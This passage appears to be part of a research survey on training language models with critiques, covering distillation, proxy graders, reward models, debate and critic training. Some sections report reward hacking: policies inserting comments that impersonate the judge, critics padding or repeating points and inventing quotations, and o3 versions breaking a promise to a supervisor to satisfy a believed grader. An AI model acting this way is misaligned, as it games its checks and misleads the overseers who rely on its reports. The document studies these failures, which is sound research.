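If that share holds for the final data, it amounts to about 400 of the 8,378 training examples. The critique-guided data therefore contains some imitation of the stronger model, both in these examples and in any commands the student copied from a comment. But the critic based its diagnoses on information the student could also see. In the search example, the tool had once printed an error about the unsupported option, so a more careful student could have found the problem without help.

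### Why imitation may cause forgetting

Mei and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to which model took the actions in the training data. To reproduce the stronger model's runs, the student has to move towards that model's way of working, and it may lose unrelated abilities as a result. In the critique-guided runs, the student practises its own actions.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured how much fine-tuning makes a model forget other tasks in *Retaining by Doing*. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a 70B model's answers to arithmetic puzzles, its accuracy on the puzzles rose by 25.5 points, but its average on other tasks fell by 36.4 points. GRPO raised accuracy on the puzzles by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks.

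Fine-tuning on the student's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting when the answers were collected once, before training. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data mostly prevented it. Mei and colleagues collected their critique-guided runs once and trained on them for three passes, so their student should have forgotten more than it appeared to. Terminal-Bench may have been too similar to the training tasks to reveal the forgetting. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, may also have limited it, since it was only a fifth of the lowest rate in the 2025 fine-tuning experiments.

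The learning rate may affect forgetting more than who wrote the training text. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the two separately while distilling 8B Llama models into 1B students. With the lower learning rate, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. With a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Forgetting differed little between students trained on the teacher's text and those trained on their own. However, training on their own text did help students solve a harder version of the arithmetic task they had practised.

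Their students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the teachers' answers in the main experiments averaged about 100 tokens, much shorter than a coding run. Mei and colleagues trained both students at the same learning rate, so the rate alone doesn't explain the gap between them. But the imitating student might have forgotten less at a lower rate, and the paper reports only one rate.

### What the coding comparison leaves open

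The researchers trained each student once and tested it three times, so the reported variation doesn't include differences between training runs. They tried only one student model and used only supervised fine-tuning. The critique-guided set had more than twice as many examples as the other set (8,378 and 3,476) but a similar number of tokens to learn (2.69 million and 2.25 million).

The choice of tasks probably favored critiques. The student had solved each of the 67 tasks at most once in three attempts alone but at least once with a critic, and the stronger model had solved them all too. Choosing tasks this way ensured that both sets covered the same tasks, but it left out every task that the student couldn't solve even with help. Only demonstrations can provide training data for those tasks, because the critic's student never succeeds.

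The comparison also lacks a student trained on its own successful runs without a critic, and such training may account for some of the benefit. A different demonstrator might also have done better. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared several teachers by training students on 8,100 successful runs from each, using the same set of tasks. The teacher that solved the fewest tasks itself produced the best students.

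### Customer service and shopping

Imitation can also fail on the task the student is learning. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to handle airline and retail customers and to buy products on a simulated website. As a demonstrator, the expert, Gemma 4 31B, did the training tasks itself. As a critic, it reviewed the student's runs with the reference solution in view, explained each wrong action and wrote a better one. The student learned to produce the explanation and the correction after a message saying its last action was wrong, but it received no such messages in the tests. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each student completed.

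| Task and student | Before training | Trained on the expert's runs | Trained on critiques and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 50.4 | 46.6 |
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 53.8 | 52.1 |
| Customer service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 53.3 | 60.3 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 19.1 | 65.3 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 16.4 | 62.6 |
| Shopping, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 15.0 | 58.9 |

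Students trained on the expert's shopping runs kept searching for products until they ran out of turns. Zeng and colleagues think these students learned how the expert explores but not when it stops. The expert completed only 53.1% of the shopping tasks, and all three students trained on its critiques did better. When writing critiques, the expert could see the reference solution, which it could not see when shopping. In customer service, removing the task information that only the critic could see lowered the students' results by 7.5 points on average.

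Neither critiques nor demonstrations were best for every student and task. In customer service, demonstrations worked slightly better than critiques for the two Gemma students, and a mixture of both worked better still, raising their scores to 53.7% and 60.1%. The Nemotron student scored 56.0% with the mixture, lower than with critiques alone.

Zeng and colleagues also trained students on the explanations alone and on the corrections alone. The explanations gave better results than the corrections in all eight combinations of student and task, by 5.0 points on average. In two combinations, the student was the expert model itself. Training on its own critiques and corrections raised its score from 65.1% to 69.4% in customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% in shopping.

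This method is closer to Critique Fine-Tuning than to Mei and colleagues' method, because the student learns to write the critic's words. It may still give a better start for reinforcement learning. After 300 steps of GRPO in customer service, the Nemotron student that started from critiques was about 5 points ahead on new tasks. The one that started from demonstrations earned higher rewards in training than an untrained one, but did no better on new tasks. The researchers tried this with only one student.

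### A teacher that follows mistakes it can recognise

In on-policy distillation, the stronger model only grades the student's text. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines what happens to those grades after the student makes a mistake, and introduces Critic-OPD, a method that adds critiques.

The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was a 4B model from the same family. The researchers took 85 wrong student answers to mathematics problems that the teacher could usually solve, cut each one off at several points and had the teacher continue. The teacher was right 82% of the time when it started from scratch, but 29% when it continued from about seven eighths through the student's answer. Half of its failures at that point ended in exactly the student's wrong answer. When the teacher continued correct student answers, its success rate never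 fell below 93%, so the length of the text did not cause the drop.

Yet the same teacher could often identify the mistakes when asked to list them, even without the reference answer. Another model, with access to the reference answer, judged 73% to 81% of the listed errors to be real. The share was about as high in cases where the teacher almost always failed to continue correctly as in cases where it almost always succeeded. These percentages include steps that only repeated an earlier mistake or followed from one, and they don't measure how many errors the teacher missed.

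Critic-OPD uses this ability whenever the student's answer is wrong:

1. The teacher reads the answer and the reference answer, quotes each sentence that contains an error and suggests a fix.
2. The student keeps its text up to the end of the paragraph with the last listed error, then writes a new ending with the critique in view.
3. The teacher grades the new ending, also with the critique in view.
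4. The student trains on the new ending without seeing the critique.

Correct answers go through ordinary on-policy distillation. For a token of the new ending, the advantage has two parts:

A = log [ teacher without critique / student ] + log [ teacher with critique / teacher without critique ]

Suppose that, just after a mistake, the student gives the first word of a correction a probability of 0.05. The teacher gives it 0.10 without the critique and 0.60 with it. The first part is log(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, and the second is log(0.60/0.10), or 1.79, so most of the encouragement to correct the mistake comes from the critique. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared continuations that corrected an error with ones that carried on with it. The corrections' advantage was 0.24 per token higher than that of the other continuations when the teacher graded without the critique,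 and 1.47 higher when it graded with the critique.

The experiments also used the same teacher in several other roles. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, over three training runs.

| Use of the 4B teacher | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 34.07 | 16.43 |
| The student imitates its solutions | 46.74 | 23.83 |
| It grades the student's answers | 50.08 | 34.80 |
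| It grades with the reference answer in view | 51.01 | 36.62 |
| It writes critiques and grades the new endings | 54.65 | 38.86 |

The students evidently still learned a great deal from ordinary grading, even though the teacher often followed their mistakes. Critiques added more than 4 points for both Qwen students. They also helped a 7B Olmo student with a 32B teacher, raising the student's score from 54.69% to 57.23% in a single run. Critique-GRPO, with critiques from the same 4B teacher, left both Qwen students below their starting scores, although this was a rival team's version of the method.

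After Critic-OPD, the 1.7B student was slightly better at recovering from mistakes than a student trained without critiques. It succeeded 2.3 percentage points more often when continuing from partly wrong answers to new problems. The two students did equally well when continuing from correct beginnings.

The critique given to the student also ended with the correct answer, although the critic was told not to reveal it. Leaving the answer out lowered the student's score by only 0.85 points. Giving the answer without the critique lowered it by 5.90 points, to below the score from ordinary on-policy distillation. The researchers suspect that a student shown only the answer learned to state answers without working them out, as in the Critique-GRPO example about the cone.

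Who wrote the new ending mattered less than whether the teacher saw the critique when grading. The average fell by 0.66 points when the teacher wrote the ending with the same critique in view, and by 1.19 when the student wrote it but the teacher graded it without the critique. These were single training runs, and the 0.66-point drop is only slightly larger than the usual variation between runs. Still, they suggest that much of the benefit comes from better grading, and that having the student write the text matters less than Mei and colleagues' explanation would imply.

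Critic-OPD used 17.2 GPU-hours for the larger student, 42% of what ordinary on-policy distillation needed to reach its best result. It used less because it needed 40 training steps instead of 80; both methods used about the same compute over equal numbers of steps. But the trained student's answers were about twice as long, averaging 10,200 tokens instead of 5,300. With a limit of 8,000 tokens or less, this student did worse than the one trained without critiques. Longer answers don't explain the whole gain, because variants that wrote equally long answers scored about 2 points lower. The method also needs reference answers, so it doesn't directly apply to tasks such as writing.

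### When the critic also writes the answer

Critique-Guided Distillation, the method that Kapusuzoglu and colleagues proposed as an alternative to Critique Fine-Tuning, gives the stronger model both roles. The student answers a question, and the teacher criticises the answer and then writes an improved one, ŷ. The student learns to produce the teacher's answer with its own attempt and the critique in view:

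loss = −Σₜ log π(ŷₜ | x, attempt, critique, ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁)

Once trained, the student sees only the question. This method is closer to imitation than the others, because the teacher writes every token the student learns to produce. Because of the critique, the demonstration addresses the student's mistakes, but the solution can still depend on steps only the teacher would have thought of.

The critique can also make those steps too easy to predict in training. Suppose the teacher's answer begins by substituting u for x². If the student would give this step a probability of 0.05 on its own, the step adds 3.00 to the loss. If the critique recommends the substitution, the probability might be 0.9, and the step adds only 0.11. The student then learns little about how to think of the substitution itself, which it will have to do without a critique when it is in use. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found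 that critiques made the updates 27% smaller, which they interpret as a more direct path to the solution. The updates could also be smaller because the critiques made the answers easier to predict.

The method nevertheless beat plain distillation from the same teacher. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 46.9% on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with the method and 43.7% when trained on the teacher's ordinary answers. Four problems on a 40-problem test account for 2.0 points of that lead, and the lead on the other four benchmarks averaged 1.6 points. The lead was larger for a 3B student, which reached 46.1% compared with 41.7%. The Llama model scored 76.1% on instruction-following, less than a point below its original score, so it avoided the sharp drop that came from learning to write critiques.

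To test whether the critiques helped, the researchers trained students on about 10,000 problems with the same attempts and improved answers, changing only the critiques. Accuracy on MATH500 was 55.5% with critiques of the student's actual mistakes, 54.0% with a fixed, generic comment, and 53.3% with critiques of answers to other problems. The order was the same on two harder competition tests, though each had 40 problems or fewer. Relevant critiques therefore added a little to what the students learned from the demonstrations.

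## Turning written comments into a reward

Most methods for training on critiques also rely on a program or a reference answer to tell good answers from bad ones. Neither exists for a short story or a research plan. For such tasks, a developer can turn a good judge's comments into scores and use the scores in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Reducing a written comment to a score discards much of its content. If one story has a dull opening and another has an implausible ending, both might score 60 out of 100. GRPO then treats them alike, and the policy gets no information about which part to change. However, a grader trained on a few thousand comments can score a hundred thousand new answers. The policy also never trains on the critic's words, so it can't copy an answer from them as it did in the cone problem, although the scores may still pass on some of the judge's biases.

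### A proxy for an expert with little time

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied tasks where experts can judge answers well but can't grade every one in a training run. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment for each. Stronger models took the place of human experts, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judging the plans. For each answer, the judge wrote a detailed critique and then a score from 0 to 100.

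The everyday grader, or proxy, was the same model that the policy started from. Training goes in a cycle:

1. The expert comments on a sample of the policy's answers.
2. The developer uses the comments to improve the proxy, either by rewriting its instructions or by fine-tuning it.
3. The policy trains on the proxy's scores.
4. Every so often, the expert grades about 100 new answers. If the expert's scores have started to fall, the policy has over-optimized the proxy, which means it is exploiting the proxy's errors.
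5. Training stops, the expert comments on the policy's latest answers, and the cycle repeats.

The fine-tuning experiments skipped the check in step 4 and updated the proxy at fixed intervals.

GRPO uses only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so Ye and Benton measured how well the proxy's advantages matched the expert's. Suppose the expert's advantages for four stories on one topic are +15, +5, −5 and −15, and the proxy's are +5, +15, −15 and −5. The correlation is

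ρ = (75 + 75 + 75 + 75) / (√500 × √500) = 0.6

When the proxy's scores correlate positively with the expert's, training on the proxy's scores should at first raise the expert's scores too. But the correlation falls as the policy changes, and in later rounds the expert's scores sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive.

Fresh comments help because they cover faults that appear only during training. When Ye and Benton restarted story training from the original policy, proxies from the second and third rounds brought the policy to the best result. The first-round proxy, which had learned only from comments on the original policy's stories, did not.

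### How much expert time this saved

Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded answers. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of that improvement each proxy could achieve:

gap recovered = (score after training on the proxy − score before) / (score after training on the expert − score before)

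Recovering 35% of the gap therefore means a gain of about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans.

| How the proxy used expert comments | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| As a rubric in its instructions | 35% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning, smaller sets of comments | about 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, largest set of comments | 100% | 100% |

The rubrics were lists of grading criteria that the expert model wrote after comparing its own grades with the proxy's. For stories, using them required about 50 times fewer expert grades than direct training, and for plans 30 times fewer. But for Haiku, the rubrics did no better than the same proxy without any comments. Even for stories, nearly all the improvement came in the first round. Each rubric drew on only ten graded answers, and most of the expert's effort went into choosing between candidate rubrics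 and checking for over-optimization.

Fine-tuning taught the proxy to write critiques and scores like the expert's. For stories, this recovered about 80% of the gap with as little as a twentieth of the expert grades used in direct training, and the whole gap with a third of them. For haiku, it recovered the whole gap with a tenth of the grades.

Writing 5,000 critiques, a twentieth of 100,000, would still be a lot of work for a person. At the three minutes ILF's annotators needed to comment on a short summary, it would take 250 hours. Critiques of stories or research plans would take longer.

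Opus 4.1, the expert that wrote the comments, also scored the results. Recovering 100% of the gap for stories therefore means that Opus 4.1 rated them as highly as stories from a model trained directly on its scores, and human readers might disagree. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

### What the grader gains from the words

The comments were more useful to the proxy than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in the largest set, the policy over-optimized it within 200 steps in every round. A proxy trained only on the comments recovered about 80% of the gap for stories, the same as one trained on both comments and scores.

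The proxy that learned from scores alone also had to produce its score without writing anything first. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from learning from comments and how much came from reasoning before grading.

A conventional reward model has the same limitation, since it reads an answer and outputs a number directly. A generative reward model writes a critique first and can use it to reach a verdict. Several methods from 2024 added critiques to reward models. In Critic-RM, the reward model generated its own. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) used critiques from other language models, which covered correctness, style and instruction following. Reward models tend to pick up superficial features of their training examples. In this paper, good critiques made them more accurate with fewer human preference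 labels.

Writing a critique doesn't guarantee a better verdict, however. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared conventional reward models with generative ones, which write critiques, on seven sets of human preferences and similar judgments. Conventional models with 8 billion parameters averaged 66% to 69%, while none of the generative models with 7 billion reached 64%. The best generative model with 32 billion parameters averaged 73.0%, slightly above the 71.8% of a conventional model with 70 billion. These models differed in their training data and starting points, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of size.

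### Rewarding a grader for good reasons

Generative reward models often compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers usually train them with a reward for picking the answer that people preferred. A model can get this right half the time by guessing, so the reward can also reinforce poor critiques.

Wang and colleagues looked for such cases in HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences. About 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, compared with 44% for a specialised 7B reward model. In one example, a model said that two accounts of the French Revolution were both factually correct and chose the better one for its structure. The human reviewer had chosen the same account because the other contained historical errors.

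Their method adds a bonus when the model's critique resembles the human one. GPT-5 mini extracts the main points from both critiques, ignores minor complaints, and measures the overlap:

precision = matching points / points in the model's critique

recall = matching points / points in the human critique

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reward is 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a right choice, and 1 + λ for a right choice with an F1 above 0.5, where λ is at most 1. When the researchers also rewarded good critiques that accompanied wrong choices, the model became less accurate.

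Models graded critiques much more accurately when they had a human critique for comparison. The researchers labelled 49 critiques as sound or flawed. When they asked GPT-5 mini directly which were sound, it was right 49% of the time. When it measured overlap with the human critiques instead, it was right 86% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 73% and 92%.

With the critique bonus, the 7B reward model's average on the seven test sets rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports the higher average as 64.8%, but that doesn't match the seven scores it lists. The critique bonus also led to a better policy. After 100 steps of GRPO, AI judges preferred the answers of the policy trained with the critique-bonus reward model 52.3% of the time, and those of a policy trained with the choice-only reward model 39.4% of the time. The critique-bonus policy's answers were also shorter, so the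 judges weren't simply rewarding length.

Only part of the training data came with human critiques. For the rest, a second model learned to predict the reward. Its predictions became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed, unless the researchers kept updating it. Ye and Benton likewise had to keep updating their proxy.

### Padding and repeating critiques

Wang and colleagues first used recall alone to measure how similar the reward model's critique was to the human one. The model learned to earn the bonus by making as many criticisms as possible rather than by writing better critiques, and its benchmark scores fell while its reward rose. Suppose the human critique makes two points. A model's critique that makes both and one other has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. If it makes both and eight others, its recall is still 1, but its F1 is only 0.33.

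F1 removed the incentive to pad critiques with extra points, but in long training runs the model began repeating the same point. Its responses became extremely long, and the bonus kept rising even as it chose the right answer less often. The researchers then told GPT-5 mini to check for repetition before measuring the overlap.

*EnGRICH* (2026) introduces a later method for training reward models on human critiques and evaluates critiques with a stricter comparison. Each of the model's claims can match at most one human point, and no human point can be matched twice. Repeating a claim therefore can't earn extra credit, as long as the grader recognises the repetition.

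### A critic who argues against the answer

The policy can also learn to fool the judge that grades it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opposing critic makes this harder. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward. Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. They used competition-style mathematics problems so that they could check the judge's verdicts against the true answers, which they kept out of the training.

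In ordinary RLAIF, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favorable votes. In debate, the same policy also acted as a critic, reading the solution and writing a short argument against it before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favored the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

Ordinary RLAIF reached 72.6% accuracy on new problems and then declined, even as the policy's reward kept rising. Debate reached 74.7% and stayed there for much longer. It closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary RLAIF and training on the true answers, which reached 77.3%. The two-point gain is modest, but the stability could matter more in practice, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

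Under ordinary RLAIF, the policy learned to insert comments impersonating the judge into its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, the solver did not learn to impersonate the judge, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

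In early debate experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and soon won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to hack the judge unless developers add restrictions like these. The critic also learned to quibble with correct solutions, even when instructed to confirm them, because winning votes increased its reward.

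When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more accurate and brought the policy's accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge. A reply made no difference with the normal judge.

Slower learning may explain part of the delay in reward hacking under debate training, which used a quarter of the learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch. In early tests, adding a critic that didn't train along with the solver gave results no better than ordinary RLAIF. Hacking was faster when the judge compared two solutions, as many reward models do, than when it judged one at a time.

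Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by another team, in which accuracy improved but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections. Both experiments used mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite mistake. It may be much harder for a judge to tell a sound objection to a story or a research plan from one that is merely persuasive.

### Whether the judge has good taste

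When a task has no correct answer, a reward is only as good as the judge's preferences. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models' preferences match those of experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points.

Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Almost all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test is weak evidence of which model is better. On 74 pairs of proposals written for different research questions,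 Fable 5 scored 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

The researchers' own estimated agreement was also only 53% before they discussed the proposals in pairs. It rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only judgments in which they were strongly confident, and reached 77% in the final set of pairs. Some early disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal. Explaining a judgment can therefore improve the human scores that a reward model learns from.

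These results cast doubt on the Haiku experiment, since Opus 4.5 provided both the training comments and the final scores for Haiku's research plans. Haiku may have learned to write plans that appeal to Opus but not to researchers. But the tasks differ. Haiku planned an experiment for a given proposal, while the task in TASTE is to choose the better of two proposals.

### Siding with the grader

Even if a judge assesses responses well, the policy may learn to seek its approval rather than what users or developers want. Both aims lead to the same behavior in training whenever the judge rewards the right behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders to tell the two aims apart (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

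The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might take such a statement as a sign that it was being tested. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

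The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Both sets of documents had made the early version more honest, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. But later versions also followed the grader's supposed preference more often on 14 coding tests where it differed from the programming style that users or developers supposedly preferred.

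Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points. Højmark and colleagues did not compare different kinds of grader, so it is unknown whether rewards based on written comments make models more or less likely to behave this way. They argue that more varied training tasks may not solve the problem, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will score well on those too.

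## Training the critic, and using one weaker than the model

The developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to write critiques for them. A model can criticise its own work, as some policies did in self-distillation. But in Variational Policy Distillation, Li and colleagues asked for critiques only of answers that had already failed, and the self-critics that Maniparambil and colleagues tested could see the reference solution. A critic without such help must first work out whether anything is wrong.

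### Rewarding judgment as well as advice

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains critics by reinforcement learning without a stronger model. An actor model answers a question, the critic judges each step and the final answer and suggests changes, and the actor revises. Both start from the same base model, Qwen2.5-3B or Qwen2.5-7B. After some initial fine-tuning of both, reinforcement learning updates only the critic.

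A natural reward for the critic is whether the revision is right. Let c(y) be 1 if the first answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and c(y′) the same for the revision. The researchers tried three rewards:

revision reward = c(y′)

improvement reward = c(y′) − c(y)

correction reward = 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, 0 if the revision is wrong

With the revision reward or the improvement reward, the critic rarely made a correct answer wrong, but it didn't get much better at fixing wrong answers. These two rewards have the same effect because c(y) doesn't depend on the critique, so they rank critiques of the same answer in the same order. With the correction reward, the critic fixed more wrong answers but kept making correct ones wrong.

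For example, suppose the critic can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and 80% of the answers are right. When it objects, the actor fixes 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. Approving everything gives an average revision reward of 0.80, while objecting to everything gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, so the critic learns to approve. Under the correction reward, approving gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and objecting gives 0.2 × 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.184, so the critic learns to object even though this lowers accuracy. A critic that objected only to wrong answers would raise accuracy to 84%, but it would need better judgment, which none of the three rewards trains directly.

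Critique-RL therefore trains judgment first. In stage one, the reward J is 1 if the critic's verdict on the first answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In stage two, the reward is

c(y′) + 0.2 × J

Both stages also penalise the critic for drifting too far from the model it was at the start of the stage. The table shows the 7B actor's accuracy (%) after one revision on competition problems (MATH), school word problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice algebra (AQuA). CTRL is an earlier method that rewards the critic only for the actor's results.

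| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 | – |
| Fine-tuned on example critiques | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| CTRL | 53.9 | 81.3 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.7 | 85.2 |

The 9.02% gain in the abstract is the average improvement over the actor working alone, and the average improvement over CTRL is 3.9 points. The judgment reward seems to matter more than the two-stage order. For the 3B models on MATH, the full method reached 48.6%. Skipping stage one lowered this to 47.6%, and removing the judgment reward and the drift penalty from stage two lowered it to 47.3%.

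After training, the critic was still weak at judging which answers were wrong. When Xi and colleagues told the system which first answers were wrong, accuracy with the 7B critic rose from 58.4% to 63.1% on MATH and from 65.7% to 78.3% on AQuA.

The critic is given only the question and the actor's answer, so it can't copy the correct answer from a key, as GPT-4o could in the cone problem. But training the critic still requires true answers to compute both rewards. And because the actor's weights never change, the actor benefits only while it has the critic's feedback.

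### Advice that a particular model can follow

Essays and research reports have no correct answers to check against, so a critic's reward has to come from a judge. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) argue that the judge should look at how the actor, the model that revises its work, uses the critique. They found that a better-looking critique isn't always easier to use. When they replaced an 8B critic with a 32B one, a judge rated the critiques 0.13 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the score for how closely the actor, Qwen3-8B, followed them fell by 0.22 points. Its revisions still improved by 0.09 points more than they had with the 8B critic.

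In one case, the actor wrote a martial-arts story in which calligraphy was supposed to shape the plot. The 8B critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and the actor made most of those changes. The 32B critic suggested reworking the symbolism, motives, climax and dialogue together. The actor added a few isolated symbols and changed little else.

The critic's reward, TAIScore, is a single score from 1 to 10 given by a judge that reads the prompt, the first answer, the critique and the revision. The judge checks whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the actor followed the critique, whether that aspect of the answer improved, and whether everything still fits the prompt. The critic writes four critiques of each answer and trains on their scores with GRPO. The actor then trains with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes its improved revisions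 more likely relative to its first answers.

The table shows results on WritingBench, where Qwen3-8B scored 72.33 before training. All the trained critics started from Qwen3-8B. The middle column shows how much one revision improved the untrained actor's answers, and the last column shows the actor's score after training, with no critic present.

| Critic | Gain from one revision | Actor after training |
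|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, without training | +1.49 | 75.41 |
| Rewarded for critiques that look good | +1.90 | 75.18 |
| Rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| Rewarded with TAIScore | +2.78 | 75.96 |
| TAIScore, critic and actor trained in turns | – | 76.72 |

The 8B TAIScore critic beat one with 15 times as many parameters, though by only about half a point after the actor's training. Three human annotators saw a clearer difference. On 50 prompts, most of them preferred the actor trained with the TAIScore critic 35 times and the one trained with the larger critic 7 times.

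Kim and colleagues also asked for revisions without giving a critique, a control that many studies of critiques lack. This improved the answers by 0.97 points, so about a third of the 2.78-point gain came from having a second try. A generic critique gave 1.01 points and a critique of a different answer gave 0.55. Critics trained for other actors helped less. Qwen3-8B finished at 74.62 when the critic had trained with Llama-3.2-3B as its actor.

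This method still depends on a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, to compute TAIScore and choose the revisions used to train the actor. The larger model now judges critiques instead of writing them. When neither judge scored two critiques equally, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked them in the same order as gpt-oss-120B 78% of the time, so the rewards don't reflect only one model's preferences.

### Critics that learn from outside evidence

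A critic can also learn from evidence that doesn't come from a model. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one claim in a biography that it expects to be false, or one test that it expects a program to fail, and an outside tool checks it. If the tool confirms the objection, the critic earns the reward. Otherwise, the writer does. The critic therefore gains nothing from false but persuasive objections, which had been a problem in debate training. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed nearly six times as many checks. When a 4B model was trained with a checker that gave random verdicts, its accuracy fell slightly below its starting level. With a critic that didn't keep learning, the same model reached 82.5%, partly by stating fewer facts.

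*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to predict in words what will follow from an action, such as a customer-service agent's reply. After the action, the model is given what happened next and predicts the rest from there. It combines the two into a short description, which the critic is then trained to predict from before the action. The same model also proposes an action, critiques it using the predicted consequences, writes a better one, and is trained to produce the better action directly. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way completed 42% of retail customer-service tasks, compared with 32% when trained with GRPO. The method had no such advantage on mathematics problems, where the whole answer counts as one action and the critic has no later steps to predict.

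### Learning from a weaker critic

As models improve, they may surpass the people and older models that supervise them. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system whose work the overseer can't reliably judge. One approach, weak-to-strong generalization, trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels and relies on the strong model not to learn all of the mistakes. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) proposes asking the weaker model for critiques instead. The critic only has to point the strong model in a direction that isn't misleading, which it can do without solving the problem or finding every error. For example, it might suggest that the answer overlooks a condition or that a boundary case needs checking.

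Their training method, On-Policy Critique Distillation (OPCD), repeats these steps:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model critiques each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer with the critique in view.
4. A filter keeps a critique only if the revision is correct and the critique is relevant and useful according to a rubric.
5. The strong model trains towards the predictions it makes when it can see the critique.

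The last step applies the SDPO loss to the first answer, with the weak model's critique as the feedback. The strong model therefore learns to write as if it had already read the critique, without ever imitating the weak model's words. In each round, the weak model critiques the strong model's newest mistakes.

The filter doesn't require the first answer to have been wrong, so a critique of a correct answer can pass if the answer stays correct. A wrong critique can also pass by luck, because a critic that just recommends a different option on a four-option question will sometimes name the right one. The rubric should catch some of these cases if whoever applies it can recognise good advice.

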